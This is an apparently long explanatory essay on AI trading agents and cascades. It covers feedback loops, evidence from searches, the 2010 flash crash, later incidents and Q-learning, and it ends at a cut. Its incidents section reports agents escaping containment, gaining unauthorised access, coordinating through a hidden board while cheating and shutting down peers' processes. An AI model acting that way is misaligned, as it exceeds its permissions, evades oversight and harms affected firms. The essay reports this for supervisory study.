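# Can a supervisor be shown that interacting AI agents will not set off a cascade?

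## What a supervisor is asked to believe

Banks, trading firms and shops let computer programs do a growing share of their buying, selling, pricing and paying. When many of these programs work in the same market, each reacts to conditions that the others helped create. For example, one program sells because the price has dropped. Its sale lowers the price further, a second program sells in response, and the first now faces a larger drop than before. Most such reactions fade. The usual example of one that did not is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee finance, have to decide whether firms may run such programs. Checking each program separately is not enough, because programs that pass individually can still form a runaway loop together.

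An *agent* is a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself. Some agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Some have learned by trial and error which actions work. Language-model agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to reason over a written description of the situation and decide what to do. A *supervisor* is the public authority that must decide whether a firm or a market may run agents. In Britain the supervisors are the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and in the United States they include the Federal Reserve. A *cascade* is a chain of reactions among agents that makes the total effect much larger than the initial shock.

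### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose an outside investor sells a large block of shares and the price falls by 1%. The agents in the market react by selling, and their sales take off another 0.5%. They react to that second fall in the same proportion, which takes off another 0.25%, and so on. The *feedback gain*, written g, is the size of the further reaction that one unit of reaction provokes; in this example it is 0.5. As long as g is below 1, the successive falls add up to a finite sum:

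total effect = shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

Every part of the fall, whatever caused it, leads to a further fall g times as large. The total fall T therefore satisfies T = shock + gT, and solving for T gives the formula, T = shock/(1 − g).

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles a shock, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above the formula no longer applies, since each round of reaction is at least as large as the one before. With g at 1.1, the total reaches about 18.5 times the shock after ten rounds and 64 times after twenty, and nothing in the loop itself stops the growth. In a real market, it stops when the sellers run out of shares, bargain hunters arrive, or the exchange halts trading.

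The total climbs steeply as the gain g approaches 1. A supervisor who believes that g is 0.90 when it is really 0.95 expects a tenfold effect and gets a twentyfold one. g also varies. It may be 0.3 on an ordinary afternoon and far higher on a day when the usual buyers have withdrawn, so a measurement that was accurate in calm weeks can be far too low on such a day.

The gain is also a property of the whole group of agents. Suppose an agent responds to a 1% fall in price by selling enough to push the price down another 0.09%. Alone in the market, it turns a 1% fall into one of about 1.1%, which hardly anyone would flag. If ten firms each run the same program, their joint gain is 0.9 and a 1% fall becomes a 10% fall. With twelve firms, the joint gain is 1.08 and the loop no longer dies out by itself.

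The formula does not include time, but the length of a round determines how long people have to step in. With g at 0.9, the loop needs 21 rounds of reaction to reach nine-tenths of its total. That gives people three weeks to notice and act if a round takes a day, but only 21 seconds if it takes a second.

*Herding* means that many agents act the same way at once, either because they copy one another or because they respond alike to the same signal. Copying is a loop, since each agent's act provokes the next, but a shared signal can move many agents without a loop. If a hundred agents each sell one unit on the same headline, the market receives a hundred units of selling even though no agent reacted to another, and g could be zero. The two kinds of herding may be hard to tell apart on a price chart, but if some of the agents had held still, the others would have sold less if they were copying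 one another and just as much if they were responding to a shared signal.

The remedies differ too. Slowing the agents' reactions to price falls weakens a feedback loop, but it doesn't stop a hundred agents from reading one headline the same way and selling at once. Preventing that requires agents that differ from one another. In practice the two problems often combine. A hundred simultaneous sales are a shock, which a loop with a gain of 0.5 doubles, and agents similar enough to read the headline alike will probably also react alike to the falling price.

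### Four assurances

A firm that wants permission to run agents, or an exchange that wants to admit them, can offer the supervisor assurances of four kinds:

1. An *impossibility claim*: no cascade can occur under any conditions.
2. A *frequency claim*: cascades occur less often than a stated rate, say once in fifty years.
3. A *conditional claim*: no cascade occurs while listed conditions hold, for instance while no more than five agents run on the same language model and none holds more than a set amount of any one share.
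4. A *containment claim*: if a cascade starts, some mechanism will stop it before losses pass a stated size.

A single cascade refutes the claim that cascades are impossible, but no number of days without one establishes it. Such days are also what one would expect if cascades were possible but rare, and the circumstances that set one off may not have arisen yet. Somebody might still derive impossibility from a mathematical model of the market, but that conclusion would be conditional on the model's premises.

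A frequency claim of one cascade in fifty years can survive a cascade, since that may have been the one, but it becomes harder to believe, particularly if the cascade comes early. An incident refutes a conditional claim only if the conditions held at the time, and after almost any cascade a determined firm will find some condition that had lapsed. Fixing the list of conditions in advance, and choosing ones that somebody can observe, guards against this. A condition such as "markets remain orderly" is worthless because it comes close to assuming that no cascade is occurring. Only a real or staged cascade can test a containment claim, because on quiet days the stopping mechanism has nothing to stop.

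### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Failing to find a hazard can be good evidence that there is none, despite the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the hazard if it was there, which statisticians call the *power* of the search. If a competent inspector goes over a house with a gas detector and finds no leak, the owner has good reason to think there is none, but the owner learns almost nothing if the inspector only glances in from the street.

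The effect of power is easy to work out. Take a thousand trading systems and suppose that 200 of them hide a flaw that can produce a cascade, so that the prior probability of a hazard, before any search, is 20%. A search with a power of 90% finds 180 of the flawed systems and misses 20. The 800 sound systems also come up clean, if the search raises no false alarms. That makes 820 clean results, of which 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%. Now reduce the power to 30%. The search finds 60 flawed systems and misses 140, so 140 of the 940 clean results are dangerous, or about 15%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures directly. With p for the prior probability and w for the power,

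probability of a hazard after a clean search = p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)]

If the search has zero power, the formula returns p unchanged. A firm could describe a strong search and a weak one in the same words ("we looked and found no problem"), but the supervisor would be right to draw very different conclusions from them.

Power also determines how much a clean search can narrow a disagreement. Suppose the firm puts the prior chance of a hazard at 5% and a sceptical official puts it at 50%. After a clean search with 90% power, the firm's estimate should fall to about 0.5% and the official's to about 9%. With 30% power, the estimates should fall only to about 3.6% and 41%, so the official would still have good reason to refuse.

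Repeating a weak search helps only if each search has its own independent chance of catching what the others missed. Under that condition, seven clean searches of 30% power are together slightly better than one of 90%. If all seven miss the flaw for the same reason, for example because they all replayed a calm month, the last six add nothing.

Whether the reassurance comes from a laboratory, a market's trading records or a simulation, the supervisor needs to know the probability that the search would have exposed a cascade-prone system. This probability, the power of the search, has to be estimated. One way is to plant flaws deliberately and count how many the search catches. The estimate is useful even if it is rough, though it covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

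Engineers who run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms present assurances of this sort in a *safety case*, which consists of a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind the argument, and a record of the doubts that could defeat it. An exchange might claim that the joint gain of the agents on its market stays below 0.5 while no more than ten of them trade at once. Its argument might be that each agent has a limit on how much it can sell after a price fall, and that ten such limits add up to less than 0.5. The evidence might be two years of the agents' trading records. The exchange would record, among its doubts, that all those records come from calm days, and that four of the firms rent the same language model, so one update would change four agents at once. Writing the doubts down lets the supervisor ask what the exchange has done about each, and makes an awkward one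 harder to overlook.

### How far firms let agents act

The newest kinds of agent have so far had little freedom in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on the technology news site DIGIT, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which held the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% use agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents carry out actions within set rules, and 22% run agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two firms, run agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

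The figures are lower than the headline 80% for activities that could feed a financial cascade. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting their plans for the coming year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades.

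These are the firms' descriptions of themselves, and, as DIGIT noted, the regulators presented them as evidence about the participants. A count of firms is also an imperfect guide to the danger, because one very large trader that did not respond could affect a market's feedback gain more than fifty small insurers that did. The survey concerns AI, but older trading programs that follow fixed rules are also agents. They have traded without a person's approval for decades, so their record is much longer.

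The absence of cascades so far is almost no evidence that language-model agents with real authority over money won't set one off, because there have been hardly any markets full of such agents. If a firm cites the calm of 2026 as grounds for giving its agents more autonomy in 2027, its evidence comes from a different system than the one the added autonomy would create.

The survey also bears on herding. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Two agents may act alike if they run on the same model, though not merely because they rent computers from the same company, and a bank has no ready way of knowing which models its competitors' agents use. 凤凰网 adds that only 24% of the firms said they understood their third-party systems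 in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, so in the other half it is unclear who would check that the conditions attached to a claim still hold.

### What supervisors now ask

For several years the Bank of England held that its existing rules could deal with AI. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, moved away from that position in *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum at Sintra on 30 June. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a potential shift towards rules made specially for AI. Breeden said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. The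 21 seconds in the example above show why. A person who must approve each sale either slows the agent to human speed, removing much of the reason for having it, or approves without looking.

Breeden's main worry about trading was that agents may respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers and so amplify volatility when markets are already under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners gave them. Supervisors used to ask whether a firm could use its models well. They must now also ask whether the system can, in her words, "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour. She did not ask anyone to show that a cascade is impossible. Of the four assurances, a conditional claim requires observing the behaviour, and a containment claim is a promise to contain it.

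She gave no estimate of how strongly agents react to one another, and said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In Project Logos, the Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design drive herding. It also wants to explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need guardrails similar to kill switches or to circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit.

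The Bank's language had hardened somewhat by the autumn. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as further illustration of how difficult it is to align and control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and links the growth of AI to deeper interconnections through common technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions. Agents of the first kind can herd without a loop, while those of the second kind can form one. The FCA's *The Mills Review* makes the related point that as AI systems move from recommending actions to taking them, the risk shifts from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. The reviewer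 adds that this is no reason to rush into writing rules.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the same subject in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He also said that traders do not yet make wide use of generative AI for autonomous trading, which agrees with the British survey. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports a further concern, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. It also reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve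 surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk, but they were worried about cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in those companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence about cascades among agents.

Barr's most concrete case was the bank run. An agent that manages a household's savings might detect a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign of strain at the bank, and move the deposit at once. Thousands of agents that follow the same interest rate would be herding on a shared signal. If their withdrawals then weakened the bank, and that weakness prompted other agents to withdraw, the run would become a true feedback loop and could be over in minutes. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade paper American Banker, gives reasons to doubt that this will happen soon, because there are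 technical hurdles and most depositors rarely move their money. Both reasons are sound for now, but they support only a conditional claim, which lasts as long as they do. Depositors' inertia is a particularly weak reason, because such agents are partly meant to spare people the trouble of moving their money.

EconoTimes also reported from the speech that major banks have already found agents that tried to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, lists the safeguards Barr proposed as explicit checks of the customer's consent to specific actions, technical controls on what agents can do, and constraints that draw on both rules and values. Consent checks address unauthorised agents but would not stop a run, because a million withdrawals that customers had properly authorised would pass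 every check. Technical controls affect the feedback gain more directly. An agent that may move only a limited sum per hour adds less to the run in its first minutes, whatever the other agents are doing, and gives the bank and its supervisor some time to respond.

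## Reconstructed incidents: the flash crash of 2010 and later cascades

The agent-driven bank run that Barr described has not happened yet, but the flash crash did, and investigators had a record of every trade in the market where it began. The main official account is a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The sequence of events below comes from an edited version of the report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

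### From 2:32 to 2:45

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Prices had been falling since the morning because of the debt crisis in Europe, and many buyers had already withdrawn. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

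At 2:32 on 6 May a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further falls in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. For a sale at least as large within the past year, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

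The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis while selling either individual shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holding, while the fund company's program sold faster because volume was rising. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and the arbitrageurs' sales pushed SPY down by about as much.

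Then the high-frequency traders ran short of other buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators' staff called a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and the offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover, even though the program went on selling until about 2:51.

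### How a volume target closes a loop

Selling a fixed share of trading volume is usually cautious, because the seller trades little in a quiet market and more in a busy one, where there are presumably more buyers. The method fails when the seller's own orders produce the volume. Suppose the program sells a contract to a high-frequency trader, who sells it to another, and it changes hands five times in all before somebody keeps it. Volume has risen by five contracts although the market has absorbed only one, so the program sells more in the next minute.

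Write k for the number of trades that each contract from the program sets off, counting the program's own sale, and B for the trading that would take place each minute anyway. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, the volume is B + kS, and in the next minute it sells

S′ = 0.09 × (B + kS)

Each additional contract therefore leads to 0.09k more a minute later, so the feedback gain of this loop is 0.09k. If every contract goes straight to a lasting owner, k is 1 and the gain is a harmless 0.09. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45. The gain reaches 1 when k is just above 11, and beyond that the program's own sales make it sell faster and faster until the order is complete. The gain can change even though the program's setting stays at 9%, because k depends on how other traders pass contracts among themselves.

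Volume can be a very poor guide for a rule of this kind. In the worst 14 seconds, the reported volume was 27,000 contracts, but the high-frequency traders took on only 200. Taken at face value, that volume would mean about 2,400 further sales under the rule. If the staff counted purchases and sales separately, the number is nearer 1,200, which is still six times what the traders took on. A program that also took account of the price, as some of those in the company's earlier sale did, could have slowed down as the fall steepened.

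### The spread to shares

By 2:45 the trouble had reached individual shares. Many market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause trading if prices moved past some threshold, so that people could check what was happening. Many of these pauses took effect at about the same time. The people in charge then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Dealers that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent the orders to the exchanges instead, where they competed for the few buyers left.

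Some orders then had no real buyer. Market makers were required to post prices at all times, so those that had withdrawn posted "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. But over 98% of the shares that changed hands in those 20 minutes traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, and by about 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

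### The dispute over causes

Most accounts of the crash centre on the mutual fund company's order. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made on the day the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit". CME Group, which runs the exchange, defended the order the same day. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May. The order made up less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the price reached its low, when it fell fastest. The fund company sold more than half of the 75,000 contracts while the price was rising.

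These figures are compatible with the staff's. CME Group divided by total volume, which counts a contract again every time a high-frequency trader passes it on. The staff also looked at the net trades of "fundamental" buyers and sellers, those who were adding to their holdings or reducing them. Between 2:32 and 2:45 these sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while these buyers bought only about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 in that time, which is roughly two-fifths of the net selling and more than the whole shortfall of buyers. The order was very large on this measure, but prices might still have fallen without it, because the remaining sellers would have faced a market that had lost more than half its buyers since the morning.

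The 5% figure weakens one part of the staff's explanation. When volume is rising fast, 9% of the previous minute's trading is a smaller share of the current minute's, so the program fell behind its target. At an actual share of 5%, each contract would have to change hands 20 times before the gain of the volume loop reached 1. The program's acceleration therefore probably mattered less than everyone else's selling in the steepest part of the fall. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and an important customer, but that does not affect the arithmetic. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some others involved were also unconvinced by the regulators' findings.

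A rival account attributes the crash to broken links between markets. In normal times, arbitrageurs buy from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in another. If they stop, as Menkveld (2017) explains, the seller can sell only to buyers in its own market, and a large order can then cause a price jump. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argued that this happened on 6 May. They treat a widening gap between the prices of the same thing in different markets as a sign of a broken link. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research, such gaps opened just before the crash, and the stocks whose links broke first also crashed first.

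One would expect that order of events if the broken links caused the crash, but also if some common strain, such as traders abandoning the riskiest stocks first, caused both. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Madhavan (2012) offers some separate support in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*. He found that how widely trading was scattered across venues helped to explain the extreme price movements.

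According to the staff, arbitrage carried the fall from futures into shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage broke down, which cut the seller off from buyers in other markets. Both could be right about different minutes of that afternoon. But a supervisor who accepts only the staff's account might want to slow the links between markets during a crisis, which would make the fall worse if Menkveld and Yueshen are right.

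The disagreement extends to facts that the records should settle. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, recounts that Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund company's program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

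In April 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in west London, with spoofing: placing large orders to sell E-minis that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. Such orders push the price down by making sellers look more numerous than they are. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders had contributed to the imbalance that led to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish how much his spoofing affected the market on 6 May. The staff's 2010 summary does not mention spoofing. A record of trades could not have revealed it, because a cancelled order never becomes a trade. Kirilenko and colleagues, whose data identify the buyer and seller in every transaction, say they could not observe orders that did not execute. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*,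 a trade-press column written almost six years after the event, still treated the cause as unsettled.

### Whether the fast traders changed their behaviour

Kirilenko and colleagues, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, could check whether the high-frequency traders' programs did something unusual that afternoon. They had the exchange's audit trail for 6 May and the three days before it, which covered over 15,000 accounts and showed, for each trade, which side had been waiting and which had accepted the other's offer.

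The researchers first identified the intermediaries, the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. To qualify, an account's end-of-day holding had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume over 3 to 5 May, and its holdings during the day had to stay within a still narrower band. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, Market Makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May whatever it did that day. If the researchers had sorted the accounts by their conduct during the crash, any that broke the pattern would have been left out of the group, making the group look steadier than it was.

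Next they estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price from one second to the next:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, Δyₜ is the change in that number, Δpₜ is the change in price, and εₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group reduces its holdings. The 21 β coefficients measure how it trades when the price changes in the current second or changed in any of the previous 20. Kirilenko and colleagues then let all the coefficients differ during the 13 and a half minutes of falling prices, and tested whether they did.

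For the High Frequency Traders, only the coefficient on the price change four seconds earlier differed significantly. With about two dozen coefficients, chance alone would produce about one such result at the usual 5% level, and a joint test found no significant change. On ordinary days, these traders also sold just before prices fell. From 3 to 5 May they made 55% of the aggressive sales (those that accept a waiting offer to buy) in the last 100 contracts before the best available price dropped, compared with 34% of aggressive sales overall. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

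Thirteen and a half minutes of data were enough to reveal a change in the slower Market Makers' pattern, significant at the 1% level, so the test had some power. But nobody has worked out how large a change in the fast traders' behaviour it would have missed, and the failure to find one may only mean that the period was too short.

The High Frequency Traders may still have contributed to the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price was dropping sharply, whereas the Market Makers held theirs until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, because holdings and prices affect each other. They found that the High Frequency Traders reacted to prices much as they always had, but a habitual reaction can still contribute to a feedback loop.

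### Normal parts, abnormal whole

A supervisor who examined each high-frequency trader's program for abnormal conduct on 5 May, the day before the crash, could well have passed them all. A second examination during the crash might have found nothing new. The traders also held small positions, which a supervisor would welcome. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, but the shortfall of lasting buyers was 30,000 contracts. The limits that protected each firm from a large loss also capped what all of them could absorb together.

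Those limits help to explain the hot-potato trading. A high-frequency trader near its limit sells, and on an ordinary day somebody outside the group buys. On 6 May the buyer was often another high-frequency trader, which soon reached its own limit and sold in turn. Each of these sales lowered one firm's holding and raised another's, so every firm could keep to its own limit while the group's total holding stayed the same.

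The pauses in the share market worked in a similar way. A market maker is prudent to stop its program when prices look wrong, and one firm doing so has little effect on the market. When many firms do it within the same minute, the buyers disappear. Anderson makes the general point in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of AI agents need not have the safety properties of its members, and may have dangerous properties that none of them has.

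Some of the parts were abnormal. The fund company's sale was the largest change in position that any trader had made in the E-mini that year, and a test that looked at size as well as method might have flagged it. The Market Makers' behaviour also changed. But better thresholds would not fix a weakness of testing one program at a time, which is that the tester has to supply everyone else's behaviour, usually by replaying past data, and that behaviour is what goes wrong in a cascade. A program tested on data from calm days will always find a buyer, because there were buyers on those days. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee now takes a similar view of AI, and thinks that faster movements of deposits and investments could strain the system even if each AI system pursues its objectives as intended.

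### Two cascades in October 2025

On 10 October 2025 a cascade ran through cryptocurrency futures markets after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. These markets let customers make large bets on small deposits, and the exchange's software closes a bet when losses have used up most of the deposit. Someone who holds $100 of bitcoin futures on a $10 deposit will lose the position before the price has fallen by 10%. The software closes the position by selling, which lowers the price and brings other customers closer to forced closure. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions that exchanges closed by force within about a day. It thought the true total was higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one forced closure a second.

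The feedback gain of such a loop is the value of sales forced by a 1% fall in price, divided by the value of sales needed to cause a 1% fall. If a 1% fall forces $300 million of sales, and it takes $600 million of sales to push the price down by 1%, the gain is 0.5. If buyers withdraw until $250 million is enough, the gain rises to 1.2, even though customers' positions and the exchanges' rules haven't changed. An exchange can work out the $300 million in advance for its own customers, since it knows the price at which it would close each bet. The amount needed to move the price depends on who is willing to buy during a panic, which nobody knows in advance.

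Ten days later a large part of the internet failed because two copies of a program interfered with each other while updating an address record. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Other computers find its database service, DynamoDB, through address records that are updated automatically. One program, the Planner, draws up lists of addresses. Several copies of another, the Enactor, apply the newest list, so that if one copy fails the others can do the work. According to AWS's published account, one Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer list and began to delete old ones. The delayed Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one. The second Enactor deleted that list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with an empty record that the automation could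 not repair.

In a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described a race between three Enactors. It followed unusual delays in acquiring the lock that is supposed to let only one of them write at a time. Each Enactor was carrying out a sensible routine, but the order of their steps caused the harm, so AWS's engineers could have tested a single Enactor for years without seeing the problem.

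Other services that depended on DynamoDB also failed, including the launching of new virtual computers and two services that run customers' programs (InfoQ, 2025). These failures spread through a chain of dependence without a loop, but a loop formed during the recovery. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with a very large number of them at once. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the longer queue caused more timeouts. AWS's engineers ended this by holding back new work and restarting machines. As in the share market in 2010, part of the mechanism was a precaution, in this case the spare Enactors that were there to make the service more reliable.

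### Incidents among language-model agents

The Bank of England's November report mentioned incidents involving "multi-agent dynamics" but did not name them in that passage, so matching them to known cases is guesswork. The most likely candidate came to light in July 2026. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, OpenAI found several cases in which its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them and gained unauthorised access to the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports from a talk OpenAI's researchers gave in August that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, and that at least one cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

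This looks like herding by copying, but Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task. The agents that met there may therefore have been inclined to cheat before they met, and it is not yet clear how much the contact added. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals, so the case is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this.

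Anderson discusses two other cases. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. People directed that campaign, and it involved no runaway loop, but it is relevant to a supervisor because each task could pass a check that the whole campaign would have failed. None of the three cases was a cascade in a financial market.

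Anthropic's researchers also saw a conflict between agents in real use and staged a version of it, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). They told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. None of the three instructions was harmful in itself, but the agents soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction and retaliated. In some runs, they used scripts that kept shutting down the others' processes.

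In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They began asking for a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A single agent that retries after a refusal does little harm, but when all of them retry, the requests crowd one another out and each refusal leads to more requests, much as in the AWS queue.

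### What a catalogue of incidents leaves out

After the 2010 flash crash, nobody can claim that cascades among trading programs are impossible in general. Reconstructions of the crash also help a supervisor write the conditions under which a narrower claim would hold. These might require that no program sells a fixed share of volume without also tracking the price, and that market makers do not all pause trading at the same threshold. Such conditions guard against a repeat of the same crash. Madhavan thought that the reforms after the flash crash should help, but that another crash with a different catalyst remained possible. Kirilenko and colleagues recall that the crash seemed an isolated event until sudden price swings hit the market for US government bonds in October 2014.

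A supervisor with a complete register of incidents could roughly estimate the chance that the next incident will have a mechanism not yet in the register, using a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for other purposes. The estimate is the number of incidents whose mechanism appears only once in the register, divided by the total number of incidents. If 20 of 50 incidents have such a mechanism, the chance is about 40%. The cases described here are unsuitable for this calculation because there are too few of them and they were deliberately chosen to be varied. The method also assumes that the next incident will come from the same kind of system as the earlier ones, which a new generation of agents makes doubtful.

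Incident registers are also incomplete, because an incident enters one only if somebody notices and investigates it. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of case studies, reports that Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The collection also describes the evidence on how agents fail in continuous operation as limited.

Better records would settle some of the disputes about the 2010 crash. Spoofing, for example, shows up in a log of cancelled orders but not in a list of trades. But records can't show what would have happened if the fund company's program had taken account of the price, or if the arbitrageurs had stayed in the market, which is the main question about causes. Answering it would require rerunning the afternoon with one thing changed, which is possible only in a laboratory or a simulation.

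## Laboratory experiments with agents that learn or reason

Researchers can simulate a small market and run agents in it thousands of times, changing one thing between runs. Most of this work has studied collusion, in which sellers who are supposed to compete keep their prices high together. Collusion is the best-studied case of harmful joint behaviour that nobody programmed, and like a cascade, it usually arises from the agents' reactions to one another. It differs from a cascade in that prices are often steady and the harm falls on customers who pay too much.

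### How Q-learning works

Most of the early experiments used *Q-learning*, a method by which a program learns from repeated trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. Each cell holds an estimate, written Q(s, a), of all the profit, now and later, that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action the program corrects one cell:

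new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the action just earned, s′ is the state it led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for that state. The discount factor δ sets the weight given to later profit, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 100, the action earns 8, and the highest estimate in the next state is 120. With δ at 0.95, the new experience gives a value of 8 + 0.95 × 120 = 122. With α at 0.15, the cell moves to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 122 = 103.3.

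The program also has to try actions that look poor, because its estimates may be wrong. Many such programs pick an action at random with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. The program starts with no knowledge of the market or its competitors.

A single Q-learning agent in an unchanging environment will, under certain conditions, find the best policy. No such guarantee exists when several agents learn together, because each agent's environment includes others that are also changing. Researchers therefore have to run the agents to find out what they will do.

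### High prices without an agreement

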